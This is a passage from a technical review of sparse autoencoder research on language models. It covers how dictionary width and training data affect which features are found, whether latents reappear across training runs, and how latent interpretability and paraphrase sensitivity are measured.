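Reconstruction error does not show which features a wider dictionary adds. To find out, Templeton and colleagues searched their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each concept appeared in the training data. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the pattern was similar in all four categories.

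A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The dictionary of 34 million latents had only about 12 million live ones, so that frequency was a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have an even chance of having its own latent in a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

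This is close to what Michaud and colleagues' model predicts when every feature is a single direction. It also means that even very wide dictionaries leave out some information that the language model can recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their widest dictionary. The reconstruction may still contain information about the others, because several broader latents can together identify a borough, but searching for a single latent would not find it.

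### New data or repeated data?

A wide dictionary also needs training data that contain the rare features. If a feature occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the chance that it is missing from $U$ independent samples is $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, a set of 20 million activations has about a 14 percent chance of containing no example, and training on the same activations again would not supply one.

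Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how far repetition can replace new data. They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with widths from 16,000 to 128,000 and an L0 of 32. For each training length, they varied the number of different activations $U$ and repeated them as often as needed. They then fitted the explained variance with

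$$\text{EV} = E_\infty - A\,n^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right].$$

These constants are separate from those in Gao and colleagues' law. $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ sets how quickly repeats become less useful. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of new activations that would be as useful as the repeated set. The fitted $R^*$ falls with width, from about 24 for the narrowest dictionary to 8 for the widest.

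For the widest dictionary and a training run of 1.28 billion activations, a set of 160 million used eight times is equivalent to about 910 million new ones. The law predicts that this lowers explained variance by only 0.3 percentage points compared with using new data throughout. A set of 10 million used 128 times is equivalent to about 90 million new ones, and the predicted loss is nearly 4 points.

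In the longest runs, the number of different activations needed to come within half a point of the best result doubled each time the width doubled, from 20 million to 160 million, or about 1,200 per latent at every width. This is consistent with Templeton and colleagues' threshold, because a dictionary twice as wide would represent concepts half as common, and it would take twice as much text to include as many examples of each. Storing only this many activations cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

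The fitted ceiling on explained variance, $E_\infty$, is 0.76, so an unlimited dictionary with unlimited data would still leave 24 percent unexplained at this L0. Gao and colleagues' scaling law gives a floor of about 20 percent at $k = 32$. The two figures come from different models and rely on extrapolation, but neither suggests that more data would remove the floor. Koriagin and colleagues also found that better reconstruction did not always mean better latents. At two of the three widths they checked, absorption rose as the data became more varied.

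### Does a lower loss mean more features?

Scaling often removes at least part of what the dictionary leaves unexplained. Templeton and colleagues found latents for rarer concepts in wider dictionaries, and Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were generally more likely to have a good single latent for each of 61 labelled tasks. The linear part of the error, where missing features are most likely to be, also shrinks as the dictionary gets wider.

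The loss curve alone cannot show how many features an SAE has learned. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the loss falls as a power of the width whether the new latents represent new features or tile old ones. Only the exponent differs, and nobody knows what exponent to expect. Feature splitting can lower the loss in the same way. To find out whether a wider dictionary represents more features, researchers have to look for the features themselves, as Templeton and colleagues did.

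Near-perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features either. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of true features. The closest latent to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it. These SAEs used about ten times as many active latents as there were features present, and too high an L0 is a known cause of mixed latents. The experiment covered only 10 of 165 planned settings, so better-tuned SAEs might recover the features much better, but their reconstruction error would be almost the same.

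## Do two training runs find the same latents?

Another way to test a dictionary is to train a second one. If activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, two SAEs that differ only in their random initial weights should find the same directions. The seed is the number that determines those weights, and a stable latent is one that appears regardless of the seed.

### Matching one dictionary to another

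An SAE's latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run may not match latent 500 in another. Researchers pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The simplest method matches each latent to the most similar latent in the other run, but several latents can then share the same match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

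Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, average the similarity over that pairing. For two dictionaries of $m$ latents, their pairwise mean correlation coefficient (pairwise MCC) is

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\lvert \cos(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}) \big\rvert ,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. A score of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a fairly close partner, or that 80 percent have an exact one and the rest have none. Because of the absolute value, the score also treats opposite directions as the same, although latents with opposite directions would represent opposite changes in the activation.

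Other researchers count the latents whose cosine similarity with their partner exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions have a cosine similarity near zero, so 0.7 is far above chance. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other preserves only about half of its squared length.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter rule. They pair the latents of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. A latent is shared if both pairings give it the same partner and the encoder and decoder similarities are both at least 0.7. They call the other latents orphans.

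### How much do the runs share?

By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more on Pythia, and about 35 percent of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Some orphans had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner had a similarity of about 0.1 to it and fired on fragments inside words. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents.

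*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) measures stability for each latent separately. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and chose one as the reference. For each of its latents, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The fraction of SAEs with a match estimates the latent's probability of reappearing. The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. They call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, as about 52 percent did, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent, as about 10 percent did.

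The headline figures come from different measurements:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M |
| Activations | MLP | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Width | 131,000 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Pairing | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | Nearest decoder direction | One-to-one, decoder only |
| Threshold | 0.7 for both | 0.7 | None |
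| Result for TopK | 30% shared | 0.75 average reappearance | 0.80 average similarity |

The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one pairing explains little of the difference. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same matches either way, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. Requiring the encoders to match as well can only lower the number of matches. Width probably matters more, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries trained on the same model. But no experiment has explained the whole gap by varying the model, width and matching rule separately.

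The type of SAE also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that L1-trained SAEs were more stable than TopK ones, which helps explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for 94 percent of latents in their smaller GPT-2 dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same order, but the L1-trained SAEs reconstructed less well:

| SAE on GPT-2 | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
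| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK among the most consistent designs and L1-trained SAEs less consistent. They chose each design's settings to maximise the pairwise MCC, and many latents in their L1-trained SAE almost never fired, which lowered its average. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, report that Paulo and Belrose also suggested dead latents as a partial explanation, but the disagreement remains unresolved.

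Raising $k$ makes TopK SAEs less stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), the share of latents that were stable on Pythia-70M was 64 percent at $k = 64$, 56 percent at $k = 128$ and 3 percent at $k = 256$. Dead latents explain only part of the drop, since just 16 percent of live latents were stable at $k = 256$. This fits the earlier explanation for mixing at a high L0, that many different dictionaries reconstruct well when too many latents can fire.

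### What do unstable latents contribute?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable latents matter by setting them to zero. Because unstable latents fire on only 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. The removed unstable latents therefore fired about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing them barely changed the explained variance and raised the language model's loss only modestly. Removing a quarter as many stable latents worsened both much more.

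Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and formatting. Automated descriptions used the word "substring" for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones.

The directions of individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but the space they spanned changed much less. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents and used them to approximate the unstable latents of another run. This worked almost as well as using the same number of the second run's own main directions. The space is large, with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of GPT-2's 768, so some overlap would occur by chance. The close agreement at each number of directions is better evidence of shared structure than the overlap alone.

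### Why several bases can be equally good

A feature that needs two dimensions shows how this could happen. Suppose its values fill a disc evenly, so that the data look the same from every angle, and an SAE represents it with three latents 120 degrees apart. Let $R$ be a rotation of the disc. Rotating all the encoder rows and decoder directions by $R$ gives a second SAE whose error on $x$ is

$$\big\lVert x - R\,\hat{x}(R^{-1}x) \big\rVert = \big\lVert R^{-1}x - \hat{x}(R^{-1}x) \big\rVert .$$

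The right-hand side is the first SAE's error on the rotated input $R^{-1}x$. Since rotated inputs are just as common as the originals, both SAEs have the same average error. They also have the same average sparsity, and therefore the same loss, so which one training finds depends on the initial weights.

If the two dictionaries differ by a 60-degree rotation, no pair of latents has a similarity above 0.5, although both dictionaries cover the same plane. If each dictionary instead had four latents at right angles, every latent would be within 45 degrees of one in the other dictionary. Their similarity would be at least 0.71, so every latent would pass the usual threshold even though the dictionaries were different.

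Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. This shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

Lim and colleagues compared when matched stable latents fire, to check whether a match in direction reflects the same feature or just a nearby direction in a shared space. The median correlation between a stable latent's activations and its partner's was 0.90, while the median correlation with the second-closest latent in the other run was at most 0.03. Most stable latents therefore seem to detect the same feature in both runs.

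They also used a classifier to predict stability from a single run. It ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87 percent of the time. The best single predictor was a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because such regions seem to allow more choices of basis.

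### What do the theorems guarantee?

Under certain conditions, a sparse dictionary is unique. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that any sparsity-constrained method that reconstructs suitable data must recover the original dictionary, apart from harmless changes such as reordering it. In the version that Song and colleagues use, two different codes with at most $k$ active latents must never produce the same activation. A suitable set of

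$$k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples is then enough. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features with three present at a time, but for $m = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$ the number has more than 360 digits. Far fewer can suffice in practice. On synthetic data with 16 features, TopK SAEs trained on 50,000 examples reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions.

Peng and colleagues prove a broader result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly $Az$, where the columns of $A$ are $M$ true directions and $z$ gives the strengths of the features, at most $K$ of them present at once. They also require, for some constant $\gamma > 0$,

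$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

The difference between two codes with $K$ active features has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, so different codes always give different activations. Every combination of $K$ features must also occur, with strengths that vary freely.

Under these assumptions, and if the competing dictionary meets the same condition, no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations exactly with at most $K$ latents per input. No dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than $K$. A smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ latents on some inputs. The theorem does not rule out dictionaries larger than the true one that use $K$ latents.

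The theorem does not apply to the synthetic plane once $K$ is 2 or more, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the condition on $A$. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness result and Gerasimov and colleagues' finding of unstable latents are therefore compatible, but they rest on different assumptions about how a model stores related features.

Real SAEs are probably too small to contain every feature and never reconstruct perfectly. Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ occurs. A dictionary of $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

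$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. In words, the feature must be common compared with all the features beyond the $m$-th put together. The dictionary must also use the right sparsity and have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other.

The guarantee is weak. If feature frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, it covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, so making a dictionary 100 times as wide guarantees only ten times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* proves that, under its assumptions, if two trained SAEs both have small errors, their dictionaries must nearly agree apart from order and sign.

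None of these theorems shows that training will find a good enough dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether SAEs trained on different text find the same directions. They found that 26 to 59 percent of directions matched across pairs of training sets for the same embedding model, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Principal component analysis usually gave almost no matches and never more than 15 percent. Changing the text is a harder test than changing the seed. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave their SAEs the same data in the same order, which probably made the latents easier to match.

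### Does more training data help?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million activations. On Gemma-2-2B, they found the following for BatchTopK, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent:

| Training activations | Same partner for encoder and decoder | Shared with the reference |
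|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so an SAE can preserve most of the model's predictions long before its individual directions stabilize.

These figures may overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print for an L1-trained SAE, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so the two runs probably started from the same weights. The comparison also doesn't show how well two SAEs trained on 500 million activations would match each other.

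More training data probably won't make every latent stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion tokens.

### Can a stable latent be wrong?

Two runs can agree because they have the same flaw. If absorption lowers the loss, training pushes every run toward the same gap. The same applies to hedging and to an L0 that is too low. Choosing the sparsity that gives the most stable latents could therefore favor an SAE that is too sparse.

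An unstable latent can also be correct. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features, average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 between runs. The SAEs had spare latents, and different runs used them differently. In their other synthetic tests, agreement between runs rose and fell with how well the SAEs recovered the true features, so low agreement is a useful warning, though it doesn't identify the cause.

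Stability depends on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

### Making dictionaries more stable

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to improve stability by keeping decoder directions close to real data. They grouped activations from vision models into clusters and made each decoder direction a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction. On the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between runs was 0.93 with this method, compared with 0.54 for TopK, and explained variance was almost the same.

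Brzozowski and Chung showed that archetypal SAEs agreed more closely between runs largely because every run started with the same cluster centres as its decoder dictionary. When they gave archetypal SAEs different starting dictionaries on Pythia-160M, the average distance between nearest directions in different runs (one minus their cosine similarity) fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17. Ordinary SAEs that started from the shared cluster centres also agreed more closely than archetypal ones did.

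Brzozowski and Chung tested only one set of hyperparameters, and their vision data came from a single class of images. Their criticism doesn't rule out other advantages of archetypal SAEs. But it shows that agreement between runs at the end of training is evidence of a common solution only if the runs started out different. Brzozowski and Chung recommend tracking the distance between runs throughout training.

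*Beyond SAEs (2026)* proposes ConSDL, a different sparse coding method. On the image model CLIP, the sizes and centres of groups of similar directions were more consistent across runs with ConSDL than with Matryoshka SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several ordinary runs and removed near-duplicates. They initialized a new SAE of the original width with the latents most likely to reappear across runs, then trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, but the method requires training several SAEs first. Further training made some of the new SAE's latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can still help reconstruction.

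## How is the interpretability of a latent measured, and when do its top examples mislead?

A latent can reappear in every training run and still mean nothing to a person, so researchers measure interpretability separately from reproducibility. They usually start with the texts that activate the latent most strongly, because these are easy to find and often have something obvious in common. But most of a latent's activations are weaker, and a label based on the strongest examples often fits them less well.

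### Human ratings

In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons from a one-layer model without knowing which were which. The rater formed a hypothesis about each one and gave it up to 14 points: 3 for confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for how well the firing tokens fit it, 3 for how well it matched the next tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. To avoid judging only the strongest activations, the researchers divided the activation range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and scored samples from each interval separately. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that the rater usually could not form a hypothesis about a neuron. The comparison left out the 11 percent of latents that were dead or almost never fired, and because there was only one rater, it could not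 show whether other people would agree.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used more raters and a coarser scale when they compared Gated and L1-trained SAEs. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. They tried to write an explanation for each latent, then rated whether the latent was interpretable: "no" (0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The raters focused on explaining the highest-activating examples, so a latent with clear top examples could get a "yes" even if its weaker ones were muddled.

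### Automated scoring

Nobody can rate millions of latents by hand, so most large evaluations use language models instead. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that works as follows:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires, mark the firing tokens and list their strengths.
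3. Have a language model, the explainer, write a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, along with new passages, and have it predict where the latent fires.
5. Compare the predictions with the latent's real activations.

In the main tests, the scorer received 100 passages in which the latent fired, 10 from each decile of activation strength, and 100 in which it did not.

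The scorer can make three kinds of prediction. In detection, it predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues devised for neurons in 2023, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

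*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) computes the detection score as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing passages identified}}{\text{all firing passages}} + \frac{\text{silent passages identified}}{\text{all silent passages}}\right),$$

so guessing gives 0.5. For fuzzing, it marks the right tokens in half of the passages. Another quarter are firing passages with the wrong tokens marked, and the last quarter are silent passages with random tokens marked.

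To check the scores, Paulo and colleagues had people rate on a four-point scale how well 81 descriptions matched the passages where the latents fired:

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost of scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 or more |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |

Different scoring methods can give the same description very different scores. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a description about verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal writing, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The description identifies the right kind of token but is little help in predicting which passages make the latent fire. A latent for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a web address but could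 not identify which parts of it made the latent fire.

### How negative examples change the score

Most evaluations choose negative examples at random from the passages where the latent does not fire. Suppose a latent fires only on "the" in abstract algebra, which occurs in 0.1 percent of passages, and the explainer describes it as "mathematical writing". One percent of the other passages are also mathematical. A scorer using the description would correctly classify every passage where the latent fires and 99 percent of those where it does not, for a detection score of 0.995. But if someone used the description to search ordinary text, the latent would fire in only about 9 percent of the passages they found.

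Harder negatives reveal the problem. If half of the silent passages are mathematical, the same description scores 0.75. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such negatives through latents with similar decoder directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this, testing each description against up to 50 random silent passages and, separately, up to 50 silent passages in which a similar latent fires. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly call a label based only on selected firing examples weak evidence, successful prediction on new positive and negative examples moderate evidence, and success against hard negatives stronger evidence.

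### What the strongest examples leave out

The choice of positive examples matters as much. Imagine a latent that fires on 10,000 of 10 million tokens. Its top 20 examples are all about chess, so a researcher labels it "chess". The full set of activations looks like this:

| Activation strength | Average strength | Times the latent fires | About chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 10 | 200 | 200 (100%) |
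| 4 to 8 | 5 | 800 | 560 (70%) |
| Below 4 | 1 | 9,000 | 1,800 (20%) |

The latent's precision for chess, the share of its activations that fit the label, is 26 percent. Weighting each activation by its strength raises this to 44 percent, which is a fairer figure if stronger activations affect the language model more. The top 20 examples alone would give an estimate of 100 percent with or without this weighting.

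Suppose each token is one test example and the scorer predicts that the latent fires whenever the text is about chess. The detection score is almost exactly 1 if the evaluator draws positives only from the top examples and negatives at random, but 0.63 if the positives come from all the firings.

Neither score measures the latent's recall, the share of chess tokens on which it fires. If the text contains 5,000 chess tokens, the latent misses 2,440 of them. These missed tokens make up 0.02 percent of all tokens, so a sample of 100 random negatives has only about a 2 percent chance of including any. A latent can therefore score well even if it misses about half the tokens that match its supposed concept.

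Real latents are also less precise when they fire weakly. When Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent fired strongly, the token was almost always in Arabic script, but only 25 percent of the tokens with its weakest activations were. They suggest that latents may behave inconsistently at low strengths because their directions differ slightly from those of the features they should represent.

Top examples often lead to descriptions that are too narrow. From one latent's top examples, Paulo and colleagues got a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When the explainer was given examples from the whole activation range, its description also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The latent apparently responds at least partly to spelling, which was not evident from the top examples.

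Descriptions based on examples from the whole activation range scored better on average than those based on top examples. Descriptions based on top examples were better at recognising passages where the latent doesn't fire, but worse at recognising weak activations. Sampling from the whole range can still confuse the explainer. For a latent that fires on descriptions of food, it led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, with a detection score of 0.54. The description based on top examples mentioned food and leftovers and scored 0.89.

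A description can also be too broad when the explainer is given only examples where the latent fires. If those examples all come from algebra textbooks, "algebra", "mathematics" and "academic writing" fit equally well, and only examples where the latent doesn't fire could rule out the broader labels.

### Testing weaker activations without a description

An automated score may be low because the latent is hard to interpret or because the explainer described it poorly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an intruder test to remove the second possibility. The evaluator sees four passages in which a latent fires, all from the same tenth of its activations, and one in which it doesn't fire but other latents do. The evaluator has to pick out the passage in which the latent doesn't fire, so guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

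Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. They were right 65 percent of the time on average and 78 percent of the time on the strongest activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores but were usually somewhat lower.

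Weak activations are therefore harder to recognise, but they are not just noise. But a latent that responds to chess when strong and to cooking when weak could pass this test, because all four firing passages come from the same tenth. Paulo and Belrose tested for this with a version in which the latent fires in all five passages, but one comes from a different tenth. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one out 51 percent of the time. Many latents therefore respond to something different, or to a weaker form of the same thing, at low strengths.

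### Does the latent fire on similar text?

All these tests start with passages in which the latent fires, so they can overlook the cases it misses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* gives an example with prompts that contain a noun. When an adjective was added to the noun, some latents stopped firing while others kept firing, yet the two groups had about the same automated interpretability scores.

Feature sensitivity measures this kind of reliability directly. It is the probability that a latent active on a text stays active when the text is reworded with the same meaning:

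$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,f_i(x)>0}\; P\big(f_i(x') > 0\big),$$

where $x$ is a text on which latent $i$ fires and $x'$ is a random rewording of it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use a looser version, in which $x'$ is a new text that resembles the latent's examples. They collect 15 short examples for each latent, 10 of them from its strongest activations, and have GPT-4.1-mini write 10 similar texts. The sensitivity is the share of these on which the latent fires. They leave out written descriptions, which made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

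In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A high interpretability score therefore usually came with a sensitivity above 0.5, but did not guarantee it. Absorption is one known cause of the exceptions.

To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a latent's examples without knowing where each text came from. These raters judged 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83 percent for real activating texts.

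Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as width increased in all seven SAE designs compared, including Matryoshka SAEs. These averages cover only fairly common latents that still fired on shortened versions of their own examples. That excluded 51 percent of sampled latents at the smaller width and 79 percent at the larger, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

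### Why latents drop out of TopK codes

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, and varied the width and $k$ separately. For rare latents, which they define as firing on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations, average sensitivity fell as $k$ rose:

| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a very small gap at the cutoff |
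|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Reconstruction improved over the same range, with squared error in the widest SAE falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Width made little difference to average sensitivity, which was between 0.570 and 0.589 at all three widths.

They attribute this to a larger $k$ moving the cutoff into a more crowded part of the ranking. Suppose the encoder gives four latents scores of 5.0, 3.0, 1.02 and 1.00. With $k = 2$, the cutoff falls in a gap of almost 2, so a small change in the scores cannot alter which latents are active. With $k = 3$, the gap is 0.02, and a slight rewording can replace the third latent with the fourth.

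A latent's margin $m$ is the distance between its score and the cutoff. If rewording changes the margin by $\eta$, the latent drops out when $\eta < -m$. Among the eighth of active latents closest to the cutoff, 94 percent dropped out after rewording, compared with 0.6 percent of the eighth farthest away. A JumpReLU SAE showed the same pattern around its learned thresholds.

Random shuffling of near-ties cannot fully explain why latents drop out of the top $k$. If rewording were as likely to raise a margin as to lower it, even a latent right at the cutoff would drop out only half the time. The latents closest to the cutoff also fell far, from an average rank of 120 to 156. The original wording may have helped put these latents in the top $k$.

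Huang and colleagues and Tian and colleagues disagree about the effects of both width and sparsity. Tian and colleagues found that greater width lowered average sensitivity and that a higher L0 raised it slightly. The two measures differ in several ways. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before applying the SAE, so a latent that fires on one token may not fire on the averaged input. They also grouped latents by how often they fire, and raising $k$ makes latents fire more often, so the rare group probably contains different kinds of latents at each $k$. In their widest SAE, about three quarters of the live latents fired too rarely to be included.

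### Repairing the cutoff

The obvious repair is to widen the gap at the cutoff. Huang and colleagues tried this, but it quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less sensitive. Their own method, pairwise rank stabilization, instead trains the SAE to keep the same latents above the cutoff. For each latent $i$ that is active on a text, it adds a penalty proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big),$$

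where $a_i(x')$ is the latent's encoder score on the paraphrase, $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the scores of the eight latents just below the cutoff, and $\gamma$ is a small target margin.

On texts not used to choose the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose by only about 1 percent. The gain was smaller on Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 1.7 percentage points, and sensitivity fell slightly on Gemma-2-9B.

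Even for GPT-2, much of the improvement may come from latents that stay active regardless of what the text means. More of the trained SAE's active latents stayed active on true paraphrases, but more also stayed active on paraphrases of unrelated texts, so the difference between the two rose only from 0.238 to 0.248.

### Latents that should respond to wording

Some latents should fail a paraphrase test. For example, the Gemma latent for variants of the word "short" should stop firing when a paraphrase uses "brief" instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about lexical features in general, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rare latents may track vocabulary or syntax. This matters for Huang and colleagues' results because they told GPT-4o to change the words and sentence structure when paraphrasing. In one case, the paraphrase replaced "musical entities" with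 "musical group", and a latent's rank fell from 128th to 155th. The drop may mean that the latent doesn't track the topic reliably, or that it responds correctly to the word "entities", which the paraphrase removed.

This objection applies less to Tian and colleagues' method, because GPT-4.1-mini is given many examples and can keep any wording they share. If every example contains "short", the new texts probably will too. But a latent could depend on a detail of spelling or tokenization that both GPT-4.1-mini and a human judge miss. The new texts would then seem to match the examples but lack the detail that makes the latent fire.

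## Do interpretable latents show that anything was learned?

A latent that fires on only one word is easy to describe, so it can get a high interpretability score. But an SAE could learn such a latent from any network that gives each word its own pattern of activity, even an untrained one. To show that a score reflects learning, researchers need a null test, which compares it with the score of a similar system that has learned nothing. In a well-known example from brain imaging, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity using a common but careless statistical analysis. In null tests for SAEs, researchers have randomised either the language model or the dictionary.

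### Random language models

Bricken and colleagues ran such a control in 2023. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the dictionary's latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

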